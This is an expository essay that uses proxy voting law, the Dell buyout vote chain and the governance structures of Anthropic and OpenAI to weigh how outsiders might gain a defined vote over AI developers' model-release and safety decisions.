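# Proxy voting as a model for outside oversight of AI developers' safety decisions

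## How proxy voting works and what it might offer AI oversight

In proxy voting, a person who has a vote authorises someone else to cast it. It is used most in publicly traded companies, because most of their shareholders never attend a meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reported in its *Concept Release on the U.S. Proxy System* (2010) that shareholders voted over 600 billion shares a year at more than 13,000 meetings, almost entirely by proxy. A large industry collects these votes, advises on them and casts them for clients.

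Companies that develop advanced AI models make safety decisions, which are choices that change the risk their models pose, such as releasing a model or loosening a safeguard. These decisions affect many people who have no part in making them. Proxy voting is one existing way for a large, scattered and mostly inexpert group to hold a defined share of a decision while leaving the judgement to someone better placed to make it. It may therefore be useful for overseeing AI developers, though its long record also gives reasons for caution.

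### Shares, meetings and the right to vote

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which supervises the managers, and they approve or reject a few major transactions such as mergers. Most of the rules come from the state where the company is incorporated, which in 2010 was Delaware for more than half of US public companies. The Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* provisions require a yearly meeting to elect directors and give each share one vote unless the company's charter sets a different number.

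A meeting is valid only if a minimum number of shares, called the quorum, takes part in person or by proxy. By default the quorum is a majority of the shares entitled to vote, and a company may not set it below one third. Most proposals need the support of a majority of the shares present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Directors need only a plurality, which means more votes than their rivals.

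Because shares change hands constantly, the board sets a record date between 10 and 60 days before the meeting. Whoever holds shares on that date may vote them, even if they sell the next day. The company's stock ledger is the only evidence of who held shares that day.

Few investors appear on the ledger. Most are beneficial owners, whose shares are held in the name of a bank, broker or depository. The SEC's investor guide *What is the difference between registered and beneficial owners* explains that a registered owner receives a proxy and votes directly with the company, while a beneficial owner receives a voting instruction form and tells the bank or broker how to vote.

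### A proxy is an agency that the owner can end

In law, a proxy is a form of agency, in which one person acts on another's behalf and under that person's authority. In *Daniel v. Hawkins* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court described the share's owner as the principal and the proxy holder as the agent, and noted that the owner can ordinarily revoke the proxy at any time. Under section 212 of the Delaware Code, a proxy also lapses after three years unless its terms provide for a longer period.

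Federal rules are tighter when someone asks the shareholders of a public company for their proxies. SEC Rule 14a-4, as published by FindLaw, limits each proxy to a single meeting and its adjournments. On every matter except elections, the card must offer a choice of approval, disapproval or abstention, and the proxy holder must vote as the shareholder marked it. If the shareholder leaves a box blank, the holder may use discretion on that matter, but only if the card states in bold type how the holder intends to vote.

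The power to revoke a proxy is also how the owner supervises its holder. *Hawkins v. Daniel* (Laster, 2022), the trial ruling in the same case, treated an owner who grants an irrevocable proxy as giving up that oversight. The facts show how such a proxy can outlive its purpose. In 1997 Joseph Pike, who controlled a venture to sell the abortion pill mifepristone in the United States, had to leave it quickly after his licensor learned that he had pleaded guilty to forgery charges. He gave three people an irrevocable proxy over his shares. One of them resigned in 1999 and wrote that the role was no longer necessary, and by 2001 the disputes with Pike were over. Another, Bradley Daniel, refused to give up the proxy and eventually collected about $10.3 million in proxy fees.

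When the majority stake came up for sale in 2021, an investor proposed $12 to $15 million for it on condition that the proxy ended. The only bid that accepted the proxy valued the whole partnership that owned the stake at a little over $6 million. That bidder was himself one of the proxy holders, so the gap is a poor measure of what the voting rights are worth, but it is some evidence that buyers care about them. Both courts held that the proxy would not bind an outside buyer, because its wording did not clearly provide for that. Delaware also treats a proxy as irrevocable only if its holder has some interest in the shares or the company.

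The emergency is the part of this story relevant to AI oversight. After an accident, a developer or a government might well appoint expert delegates in a hurry and, to make them independent, give no one the power to recall them.

### One vote, from the saver to the inspector

Court records rarely show what happened to a particular vote. *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* (Laster, 2016) is an exception. This Delaware ruling concerned the 2013 buyout of the computer maker Dell by its founder, Michael Dell, and the investment firm Silver Lake. To decide whether certain funds had voted for the deal, the judge traced their votes through every firm that handled them.

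| Link | In the Dell vote | What it did | Decided or transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | Anyone with money in the fund | Owned part of the fund, but no Dell shares | Neither |
| Fund | T. Rowe Price Equity Income Fund | Was beneficial owner of 16.5 million Dell shares | Left the decision to its adviser |
| Investment adviser | T. Rowe Price | Chose how to vote | Decided |
| Voting platform | Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) | Announced the meeting, made recommendations, forwarded the choices | Advised and transmitted |
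| Vote processor | Broadridge | Matched choices to shares and signed the proxies | Transmitted |
| Custodian | State Street, a bank | Held the shares for the fund and authorised Broadridge to sign | Transmitted |
| Depository | Depository Trust Company (DTC) | Held the shares for the custodian and passed on the right to vote | Transmitted |
| Proxy holders | Two Dell representatives | Cast the votes at the meeting | Transmitted |
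| Inspector | IVS Associates | Counted | Neither |

*Mass Corporate Governance* (2026), a law review article, points out that whether savers control the votes attached to their investments depends on the type of intermediary. It compares two people who own the same basket of stocks. If the first holds it through a mutual fund, the fund's manager chooses how to vote and is under strong regulatory pressure to vote nearly everything. If the second holds it through a retail broker, the investor chooses, and the broker may not vote on most matters when the investor gives no instructions. Any scheme that gives votes to the public would also need a rule for people who don't vote, and US law has opposite rules for these two investors even though their holdings are economically identical.

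T. Rowe's software filled in each ballot according to the firm's standing policies, which by default favoured a merger that management supported. The software then emailed the portfolio managers who held the stock, who could keep or change the vote. Before the meeting planned for July 2013, six managers decided to oppose the buyout. A governance specialist changed the vote, and an analyst entered the new instructions into the ISS system.

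Broadridge then received T. Rowe's instructions through ISS. Its legal authority to vote started with Cede & Co., the name in which DTC registers its shares. Dell's ledger listed Cede as the holder of 1.54 billion of the 1.76 billion shares, or 87 per cent. DTC signed an omnibus proxy, a single document that hands the vote to the banks and brokers for which it holds shares, so Cede had no say in Dell's sale. State Street, one of those banks, had given Broadridge a power of attorney. Broadridge could sign only as the owners instructed, except where exchange or SEC rules allowed a vote without instructions.

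Broadridge sent the proxies to a firm working for Dell, and two Dell representatives cast them, including those against the deal that Dell's board was recommending. This caused no scandal because the instructions left them no choice. As a further check, the Delaware Code's *Voting procedures and inspectors of elections* (2020) requires the company to appoint at least one inspector before the meeting, who must take an oath of strict impartiality. IVS found that 1.45 billion shares were represented, 83 per cent of the total and well over a quorum. It counted 1,013 million for the buyout, 400 million against and 40 million abstaining. The votes in favour mistakenly included those of the T. Rowe funds whose managers had opposed the buyout. *The Hanging Chads of Corporate Voting* (Kahan and Rock, 2008) describes the system as "noisy, imprecise and disturbingly opaque", which fits this error.

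Some chains are longer still. *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis* describes beneficiaries who delegate to an asset owner such as a pension fund, which delegates to a manager, whose voting team may rely on outside research. Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos, who wrote the paper, work at a company that sells voting software. In their view, concentrating votes in intermediaries moves the risk that an agent will neglect the principal's interests to another link in the chain, rather than removing it.

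### Solicitors, proxy advisers and investment advisers

Three separate trades work along this chain, and their names invite confusion.

Proxy solicitors collect votes, usually for one side. A company hires a solicitor to identify the largest beneficial owners and to telephone shareholders and urge them to vote as management recommends, though it may also hire one simply to reach a quorum. Challengers who want their own candidates on the board compete for the same proxies. Congress brought proxy solicitation under federal rules in 1934. O'Brien, in *The White House Executive Order on Proxy Advisors*, quotes the committee report, which explained that with ownership widely scattered, management "was able to perpetuate itself in office". Management could use proxies to avoid the accountability they were supposed to provide, and an AI developer that gathered its own overseers' proxies could do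 the same.

Proxy advisers sell research and voting recommendations to investors who face far more ballots than they can study. The two dominant firms are ISS and Glass Lewis. Clients don't have to follow the recommendations, but the SEC noted that some also authorise their adviser to submit their votes, which leaves little separation between advising and voting.

Investment advisers manage other people's money and often vote their clients' shares. They owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, and for mutual funds that duty extends to voting. In the Dell case, T. Rowe was the investment adviser, and ISS both advised it on how to vote and delivered its votes. This overlap is one reason people who complain about "the proxy advisers" sometimes mean quite different activities.

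### The case for the analogy and the strains on it

An AI developer's safety decisions affect people outside the company, who may use its models, compete with them for work, or be harmed by an accident or someone else's misuse. These people usually have no vote, although Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a body other than their ordinary investors a role in choosing directors. Under a proxy voting model, outsiders might hold votes on some safety decisions and delegate them to competent overseers. They would almost have to delegate, because judging whether a model is safe to release requires expertise and often confidential evidence.

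The Delaware Code allows proxy voting without shares. A corporation's charter may give votes to its bondholders, who own no part of it. Nonstock corporations, which include many nonprofits, have members instead of shareholders. By default, each member has one vote and may cast it by proxy, with the same three-year limit.

One attraction of using proxy voting for AI oversight is that each voter's say would have a defined weight. The record date fixes how many votes a shareholder has, and an inspector counts them, whereas a developer that merely consults the public decides afterwards how much the answers matter. Votes with a defined weight can still have no effect. The Dell ballot also carried an advisory vote on payments to departing executives, and a board can ignore the result of an advisory vote. The other attraction is that voters who cannot assess a safety case could lend their votes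 to someone who can, give instructions on the one question they care about, and take the votes back if the delegate disappoints them.

The first strain concerns what voters have in common. Delaware's judges defer to shareholder votes because, as the Delaware Supreme Court repeated in 2023, the alignment of voters' economic and voting interests gives the vote legitimacy. Courts therefore still scrutinize bought votes and other arrangements that separate those interests. Shareholders do disagree, as they did over the Dell merger. Michael Dell was on the buying side, so the inspector gave a second tally that excluded the votes of holders affiliated with the buyers, which was 734 million to 400 million. But the sellers were arguing only about the price, and the buyers responded to the opposition by raising it to $13.88 a share.

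People affected by AI share no such quantity. A patient who wants a more capable medical model soon and a translator who is losing work to the current one may both vote sensibly in opposite ways, and neither vote is a judgment about a common good. A majority would show what most of these voters want, but its authority would have to come from somewhere else, most plausibly from the principle that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. That principle doesn't clearly settle how much say each person should have.

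The second weakness in the analogy is that outside voters can't leave as shareholders can. Shares are freely saleable by default, so an investor who loses a vote, or loses faith in everyone casting votes, can sell. The sale normally ends any proxy as well. Someone who objects to a released model can decline to use it but will still be affected by it. Outside voters would therefore rely far more than shareholders on being able to revoke a proxy, and a right to change delegates once a year would do little to help them if the developer released several models in the meantime.

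## The votes AI developers already give to trustees, foundations and staff

Anyone designing an outside vote on AI safety has to start from the votes developers have already given. Some belong to people the developer wanted to be independent of its investors, who are the closest thing the industry has to outside overseers with a formal say. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most elaborate arrangements. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

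### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It offered 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, lists five classes of shares, including Class A. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), written after the listing, gives the same division of votes.

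| Class | Holder | General shareholder votes | Directors | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together at most 49.9% | A minority say in three of seven seats | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | None | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% | Decides three of seven seats | No |
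| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of seven | No |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No vote in ordinary elections | No |

Class A shares never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many exist, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public investors are therefore always in the minority, and Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. The press valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion that Vonk cites implies about 18 billion shares in total at the offer price. On those figures, the founders own a little over 9 per cent of the company and control most of its general votes.

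Class N stock has the same economic rights as Class A but no vote. Many of its holders have interests in Anthropic that go well beyond the share price. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google, which develops rival models, paid Anthropic about $10 billion for stock at the listing and still offers another $10 billion of conditional financing. When a partner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes. Those votes come out of the public's 49.9 per cent, so a large sale would dilute other public investors' votes but not the founders' majority. Anthropic also put about 847 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, which therefore has a large financial stake but no vote.

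The F, T and E shares carry votes but no financial claim on the company. Delaware's courts defer to shareholders because their economic and voting interests are aligned, and Anthropic has deliberately separated those interests. It reasons that people with a financial claim on the company should not be trusted with its riskiest decisions. A scheme of outside votes would rest on the same reasoning.

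### The founders' majority

Founder LLC owns the F share, so no founder can vote it alone. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the LLC's first members as the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) points out that Mann, another co-founder, is not among them.

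The founders who remain in the company decide by majority how to vote the share, so four of the seven can cast the whole 50.1 per cent even if the other three object. If only three founders remain, two of them can do the same.

If no majority of the founders can agree, the F share follows the Class A vote. Suppose Class A holders vote 60 to 40 against a proposal. The F share's 50.1 points then divide in the same ratio, about 30 against and 20 in favour, so the overall result is also 60 to 40 against. This is a form of mirror voting, which some investment funds also use, and it leaves the decision to the Class A holders, including the founders as ordinary shareholders. Deadlocks will probably be rare, because seven people answering a yes-or-no question can deadlock only if someone abstains, although an even split becomes possible once one of them has left.

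The F share lapses when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Founders can give away up to 98 per cent of their shares and stay in, so the 80 per cent that each has pledged to give away would not force them out. When the F share lapses, the extra voting power passes to ordinary shareholders, according to the founders' letter that Vonk summarises. These shareholders, including public investors, would decide general shareholder votes and elect three directors, but the trust would still elect the other four because the T share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, adds that the board would at that point split into three groups serving three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only some of the directors each year, an arrangement companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers.

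The case for founder control is that it lets a developer accept a commercial loss for the sake of safety. In their letter, the founders reserve the right to move more slowly than they could, even if that puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and they cite a model they initially held back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. At an ordinary listed company, shareholders who disliked such a decision could vote out the directors behind it. Anthropic also describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

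Critics answer that the same insulation would protect a decision to move too fast. Vonk complains that Anthropic has deliberately switched off shareholder oversight and left governments as the only outside check. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that technology companies that listed with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns offer some reassurance to investors who gave up their votes, but they are not evidence about safety because they do not include the harm that a company's products do to other people.

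### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop

The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and four were filled when the company filed its prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

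Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees, according to a company statement that the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that this could either help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

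Reports have disagreed about what the trustees can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described a trust that could fill the board and block important decisions. Four days later Anthropic filed its prospectus, which, as Popular AI notes, explicitly states that the trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy.

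The prospectus gives the trust the power to elect and remove the Class T directors, but no other vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The trust therefore cannot veto a company decision itself. It can block one only through the directors it elects, who can vote on the board to stop management.

To halt a model's release by that route, the trustees would first have to learn of the plan in time. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain key actions by the board, and the charter in force just before the listing still contained one. The examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Releasing a model to customers may not count as a transfer. The trustees would then have to persuade their four directors to oppose the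 release, or replace those who refused. If the other three directors favoured the release, all four would have to oppose it. Management would then have to carry out the board's decision.

The trust has already lost its one-seat majority on the board once. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not filled his seat in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority during those roughly five months by filling the seat.

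The prospectus is also unclear about who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on that question. The board does have a safety and risk committee. At the time of filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom the trust had put on the board.

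Anthropic defends the trust as a safeguard for rare and extreme events. It expects the trustees to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders have reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. It does not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Choosing directors is a sensible tool for that purpose because directors can hire, reward and dismiss the leaders, but it is much less suited to decisions that have to be made within a week.

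Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less impressed and judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The trustees' careers give this view some support. Anthropic puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it intends trustees to have, but the four in office in October had built their reputations in global health, national security, economics and physics. Trustees who cannot assess a safety case themselves will find it hard to tell whether the directors they pick have assessed it well, even if picking directors mostly requires being a good judge of people.

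Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. In early October, neither the trust's governing agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which the trust appears to be party to, was public. As loops observes, the voting agreement might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways.

### Staff votes and the power to overrule the trustees

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes, and loops presumed that any means of dissolving the trust was in the unpublished trust agreement.

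The listing changed the position by adding the F and E shares. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Earlier reporting also suggests this. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that Anthropic planned to give staff a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes the resulting Class E votes as covering specified protections. The most likely interpretation is that the founders and staff can displace the trust's choices only by using their F and E shares together.

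The strength of this check depends on what staff can vote on. A vote on removing one director elected by the trust would be a limited intervention, but a vote that could end the trust's right to elect a majority would make the whole arrangement depend on employees' approval. The cover of the prospectus refers only to "certain limited matters" and leaves the detail to a later section on capital stock. Anyone copying the design would need the exact terms from that section, including what share of the staff must agree and whether the vote covers appointments, removals or both.

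There are good reasons to want staff in this position. They know more about the company's models than any outsider, and they might refuse to help if the founders tried to push aside trustees who were insisting on caution. But employees also hold ordinary shares, so a delayed release may cost them money, and several of the founders are their managers. These pressures may well lead staff to side with the founders when their separate consent matters most.

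Class E is nonetheless a useful precedent for outside oversight. Its holders have votes because of their relationship to the company, not because they invested in it, and they can vote only on named subjects. A charter could define a similar class for people outside the company.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation holds 26 per cent of the company's equity, but its control does not depend on that stake. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Anthropic's trust, by comparison, chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors.

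The memorandum also lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, require changes to safety procedures or even halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This matters because a committee that could only enforce the thresholds would be powerless if management had set them too low.

The committee can interrupt a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for handling severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Because a release can go ahead without the committee's approval, the committee's members need enough information and time to object.

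Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Anyone on both boards who votes to halt a release hurts a company they help to run. The overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors, because its own directors would sometimes have to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But with so many shared directors, Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation's stake in the company adds to the problem, since its wealth rises with the company's, whereas Anthropic's trustees have nothing to gain.

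OpenAI has gone some way to meet the objection. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, which holds the most important safety power, sits only on the Foundation's board, not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Outsiders still have few ways to tell how well the arrangement works because, as Aprill says, the law does not require such companies to publish much about their governance.

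### How people without votes reversed OpenAI's board

OpenAI's earlier structure failed its best-known test. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors controlled a commercial subsidiary, much as the Foundation does now. On 17 November the directors, who alone had a vote on the matter, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors responsible for it were leaving.

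OpenAI's directors clearly had the legal authority to decide, but they gave way because the company their votes controlled would have been worth little, and could have done little, without its staff. The employees could leave together and take the company's abilities to a competitor, which made their threat stronger than a shareholder's threat to sell.

It is unclear whether the episode was a defeat for safety. Fortune mentions reports that safety concerns played a part in the dismissal, but an independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how staff would respond if overseers blocked a dangerous model and explained why. It is better evidence that a board's right to dismiss a chief executive can fail within days if staff and investors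 side with the chief executive.

Some critics of guardian boards think the underlying mistake was to give people power without accountability. Fortune compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, which had an independent board while Unilever owned it. Seven US states withdrew pension investments worth almost $1 billion in a dispute over the brand's politics. A critic of the arrangement told the magazine that its guardians could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". On this view, OpenAI's employees supplied a check that the formal structure lacked. But staff and investors are the people most likely to lose money when an overseer says no, and if they can remove the overseer by threatening to leave, it stays independent only until its decisions cost them too much.

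OpenAI's 2025 memorandum strengthened the formal powers of the Foundation and its committee, but it cannot stop employees from resigning. Anthropic's Class E shares may help a little by giving staff a lawful way to object on some matters before they walk out. Overseers at either company would be in a stronger position if they explained in advance what would lead them to intervene, so that staff could not mistake a safety decision for a personality conflict.

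### Founder control at other developers

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting rights, according to Webull, so he can pass or defeat any proposal that needs a simple majority. Alphabet, Google's parent, has long had a similar structure, in which its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of a class of shares with ten votes each. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, is now publicly listed and has a dual-class structure that gives Elon Musk substantial voting power.

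Such arrangements are becoming normal. According to Ritter's data, 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* places Anthropic's F share in this trend. Anthropic differs from Meta in that the trust has a majority on the board and several founders must agree.

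Buying shares is therefore a poor way for outsiders to gain oversight. A campaign that won over every independent shareholder at Meta would still lose to Zuckerberg. A similar campaign at Anthropic would lose to the F share unless the founders were divided.

### Who can recall these delegates

Few of the votes described above work like an ordinary proxy, which its owner can direct and take back.

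| Voter | On whose behalf | Who can recall it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC | Its members | Nobody, until fewer than three founders remain | Anthropic's general votes and three directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Humanity, under Anthropic's stated purpose | The trustees, when terms end; apparently founders and staff can overrule it together | Four Anthropic directors |
| Anthropic's staff | Themselves | Nobody, because they are not delegates | Limited matters |
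| OpenAI Foundation | The public, through its charitable mission | No outside voters | Every director of the commercial company |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The Foundation | Presumably the Foundation's board | Safety procedures and whether to halt a release |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Himself | Nobody | Meta's shareholder votes |

Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders vote in their own right, so founder control is not delegation. Public investors accepted that control when they bought their shares.

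The trust and the Foundation act for people who did not appoint them and cannot dismiss them. The irrevocable proxy that Joseph Pike granted in 1997 also made its holders independent by removing the owner's control. The trust and the Foundation have better safeguards than that proxy. Anthropic's trustees serve short terms and have no financial stake, and OpenAI made its commitments to California's attorney general, an elected official who can hold the company to them. Neither safeguard lets members of the public replace a trustee who has stopped paying attention.

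Recall does exist one step further down, since the trust can remove the directors it elects and the Foundation can remove all of OpenAI's. But a director has more discretion than a proxy holder. The two representatives who cast the Dell votes had to follow their instructions, whereas a director of a public benefit corporation must weigh investors' interests against the public purpose and use independent judgement. The trust can choose a director who cares about safety and dismiss that person later, but it cannot tell the director how to vote.

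Only OpenAI's committee has a defined power over a release, and this affects where an outside vote would do the most good. If the public elected some of Anthropic's trustees, those trustees would choose directors, who supervise the managers who release a model. Members of OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release themselves, so electing them would bring voters much closer to the decision. Voters would also depend on those few people to stand firm against the staff and investors who prevailed in 2023.

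## Choosing who votes and how much each vote counts

Before outsiders can elect or instruct a developer's overseers, someone must decide which outsiders can vote and how many votes each gets. Companies decide both by attaching votes to shares. The incentive-based reasons for doing this also favour giving some votes to people who own no shares when a product could do great damage.

### Why votes follow shares

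The standard defence of giving shareholders the vote comes from two American legal scholars, Easterbrook and Fischel, in *Voting in Corporate Law* (1983) and a later book. Hayden and Bodie summarise the argument before attacking it in *One Share, One Vote and the False Promise of Shareholder Homogeneity*. A company owes its lenders, employees and suppliers fixed sums and pays them first. Shareholders receive whatever remains, which lawyers call the residual. If a new project succeeds, a lender gains only a little extra security, while shareholders take most of the gain. They also take most of the loss if it fails, so they have the best incentive to weigh one against the other.

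By the same reasoning, each share should carry an equal vote because it carries an equal part of the residual. Hayden and Bodie give the example of a shareholder with 52 per cent who appoints herself chief executive. She receives all of the salary but bears only 52 per cent of its cost. Someone who controlled the company with a tenth of the shares would bear only a tenth of the cost and would have more reason to be greedy. Courts are wary of bought votes because of the same mismatch. The seller keeps the whole price, but everyone shares the damage from a bad decision.

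For much of the nineteenth century, the default in companies was one vote per shareholder, as in a partnership, and more than a third of a sample of charters from 1825 to 1835 followed this rule. Other companies adopted what Alexander Hamilton called a "prudent mean", under which a holder of five shares might have five votes and a holder of 100 shares only ten. Hamilton wanted to stop a few large shareholders from monopolising the first Bank of the United States. Partners in a business can still divide votes by contribution, seniority or experience, and Hayden and Bodie know of no scholar who considers this a flaw in partnerships.

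### When the loss falls on people who own nothing

Hayden and Bodie make two objections to the standard defence. First, shareholders don't all want the same thing, since a founder, a pension fund and a foreign government may hold the same stock for quite different purposes. Second, even if they all wanted profit, that would make their votes easier to add up but wouldn't show that nobody else should have one. Saying that shareholders own the company doesn't explain why they should vote either, because they bought a bundle of rights that may or may not include a vote. In politics, by contrast, arguments about who may vote are often about who has a stake in the result.

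The residual argument also assumes that everyone else has a contract that settles what the company owes them. This is roughly true of a bank, but not of a bystander whose hospital closes after criminals use an AI model to attack its network.

In an invented example, releasing a model would earn a developer's shareholders $2 billion but carry a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would destroy the $100 billion company and do $500 billion of damage to other people. Shareholders would compare a gain of $2 billion with an expected loss of $1 billion and vote for the release. For everyone together, the expected loss is $6 billion, three times the gain, leaving aside any benefit to users. The threat of lawsuits would not change the shareholders' vote, because they would already lose the whole company in the accident and a court cannot collect more than the company has.

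By Easterbrook and Fischel's logic, outsiders have a better incentive than shareholders to prevent an AI accident, because the people who bear the last part of the loss are mostly outsiders. But outsiders would also be a lopsided electorate, since they would share in the harm but not the profit. Those who had no use for the model might reject a release with a tiny risk and very large benefits to others. The incentive argument therefore supports giving outsiders a say alongside shareholders on decisions that could do great damage outside the company, but not on prices or executive pay.

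### Who may hold a vote in a Delaware company

A Delaware company cannot simply give the public a vote. The Delaware Code provides for votes by stockholders and, if the charter allows it, by bondholders. Section 221, the provision on bondholders, also covers holders of "other obligations". The charter can treat all these holders as stockholders wherever the law requires a shareholder vote, and can give them a stockholder's right to inspect the company's records. A developer could in principle issue a token bond to an oversight body, but a special share is the more familiar tool.

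The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* provisions let a company's charter create a class of shares with full, limited or no voting powers. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Supreme Court of Delaware confirmed that a share may carry votes and almost nothing else. The Cohen and Lehrman families had equal control of the grocery company Giant Food, and each elected two directors. To prevent deadlock, they created a single share that elected a fifth director. Its holder could receive no dividends and would get only the share's $10 face value if the company closed. Jacob Lehrman later argued that a share with votes and no real stake in the company was against public policy. The court disagreed because the Code allows shares with only voting rights, as well as shares with only property rights.

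Shares that carry votes but no economic ownership are now routine. An opinion from the Delaware Courts describes a common structure for listing a business on a stock exchange in which insiders hold such shares. The insiders still own part of the underlying business in another way, but an outside overseer would have no such stake.

A share's voting powers can also depend on events outside the charter, including a decision by "any person or body", if the charter clearly explains how. An AI developer could use this to give an oversight body a share that normally carries no votes but gains a vote on a model's release when a named testing institute finds that the model has passed a danger threshold.

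The alternative is a contract. *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's set of governance options for AI developers, covers both routes. An outside organisation could hold a "golden share" that lets it halt specified violations of the company's mission. Or a council of experts and members of the public could have a seat on the board, or a contractual role like that of Meta's Oversight Board. A contract is quicker to arrange because it doesn't require a change to the charter, but it is probably weaker. The usual remedy for a broken contract is compensation, and an oversight body that lost no money when the developer ignored it would have little to claim. The contract would therefore have to let the body ask a court to stop the release.

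Existing shareholders can also form a voting trust by transferring their shares to a trustee who votes them. Voting trusts were limited to ten years when the court decided the Giant Food case, but the Code now allows the parties to set the length in their agreement. The trustee receives only the votes those shareholders already had, so a voting trust at a founder-controlled company would achieve little unless the founders joined it.

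Whichever arrangement a designer chooses, the terms for ending it matter as much as the votes. Giant Food could buy back the tie-breaking share for $10 if four of its five directors agreed, so the two families could remove its holder whenever they were united. Similarly, if an AI developer's own directors can redeem an overseer's share, they can remove the overseer when they agree to do so.

### Voting weight and voting power

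A voter's share of the votes can be a poor guide to the voter's influence. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures influence by how often a voter is decisive. A voter is decisive in a combination of voters that has enough votes to win but would lose without that voter. The voter's index is the number of combinations in which that voter is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters.

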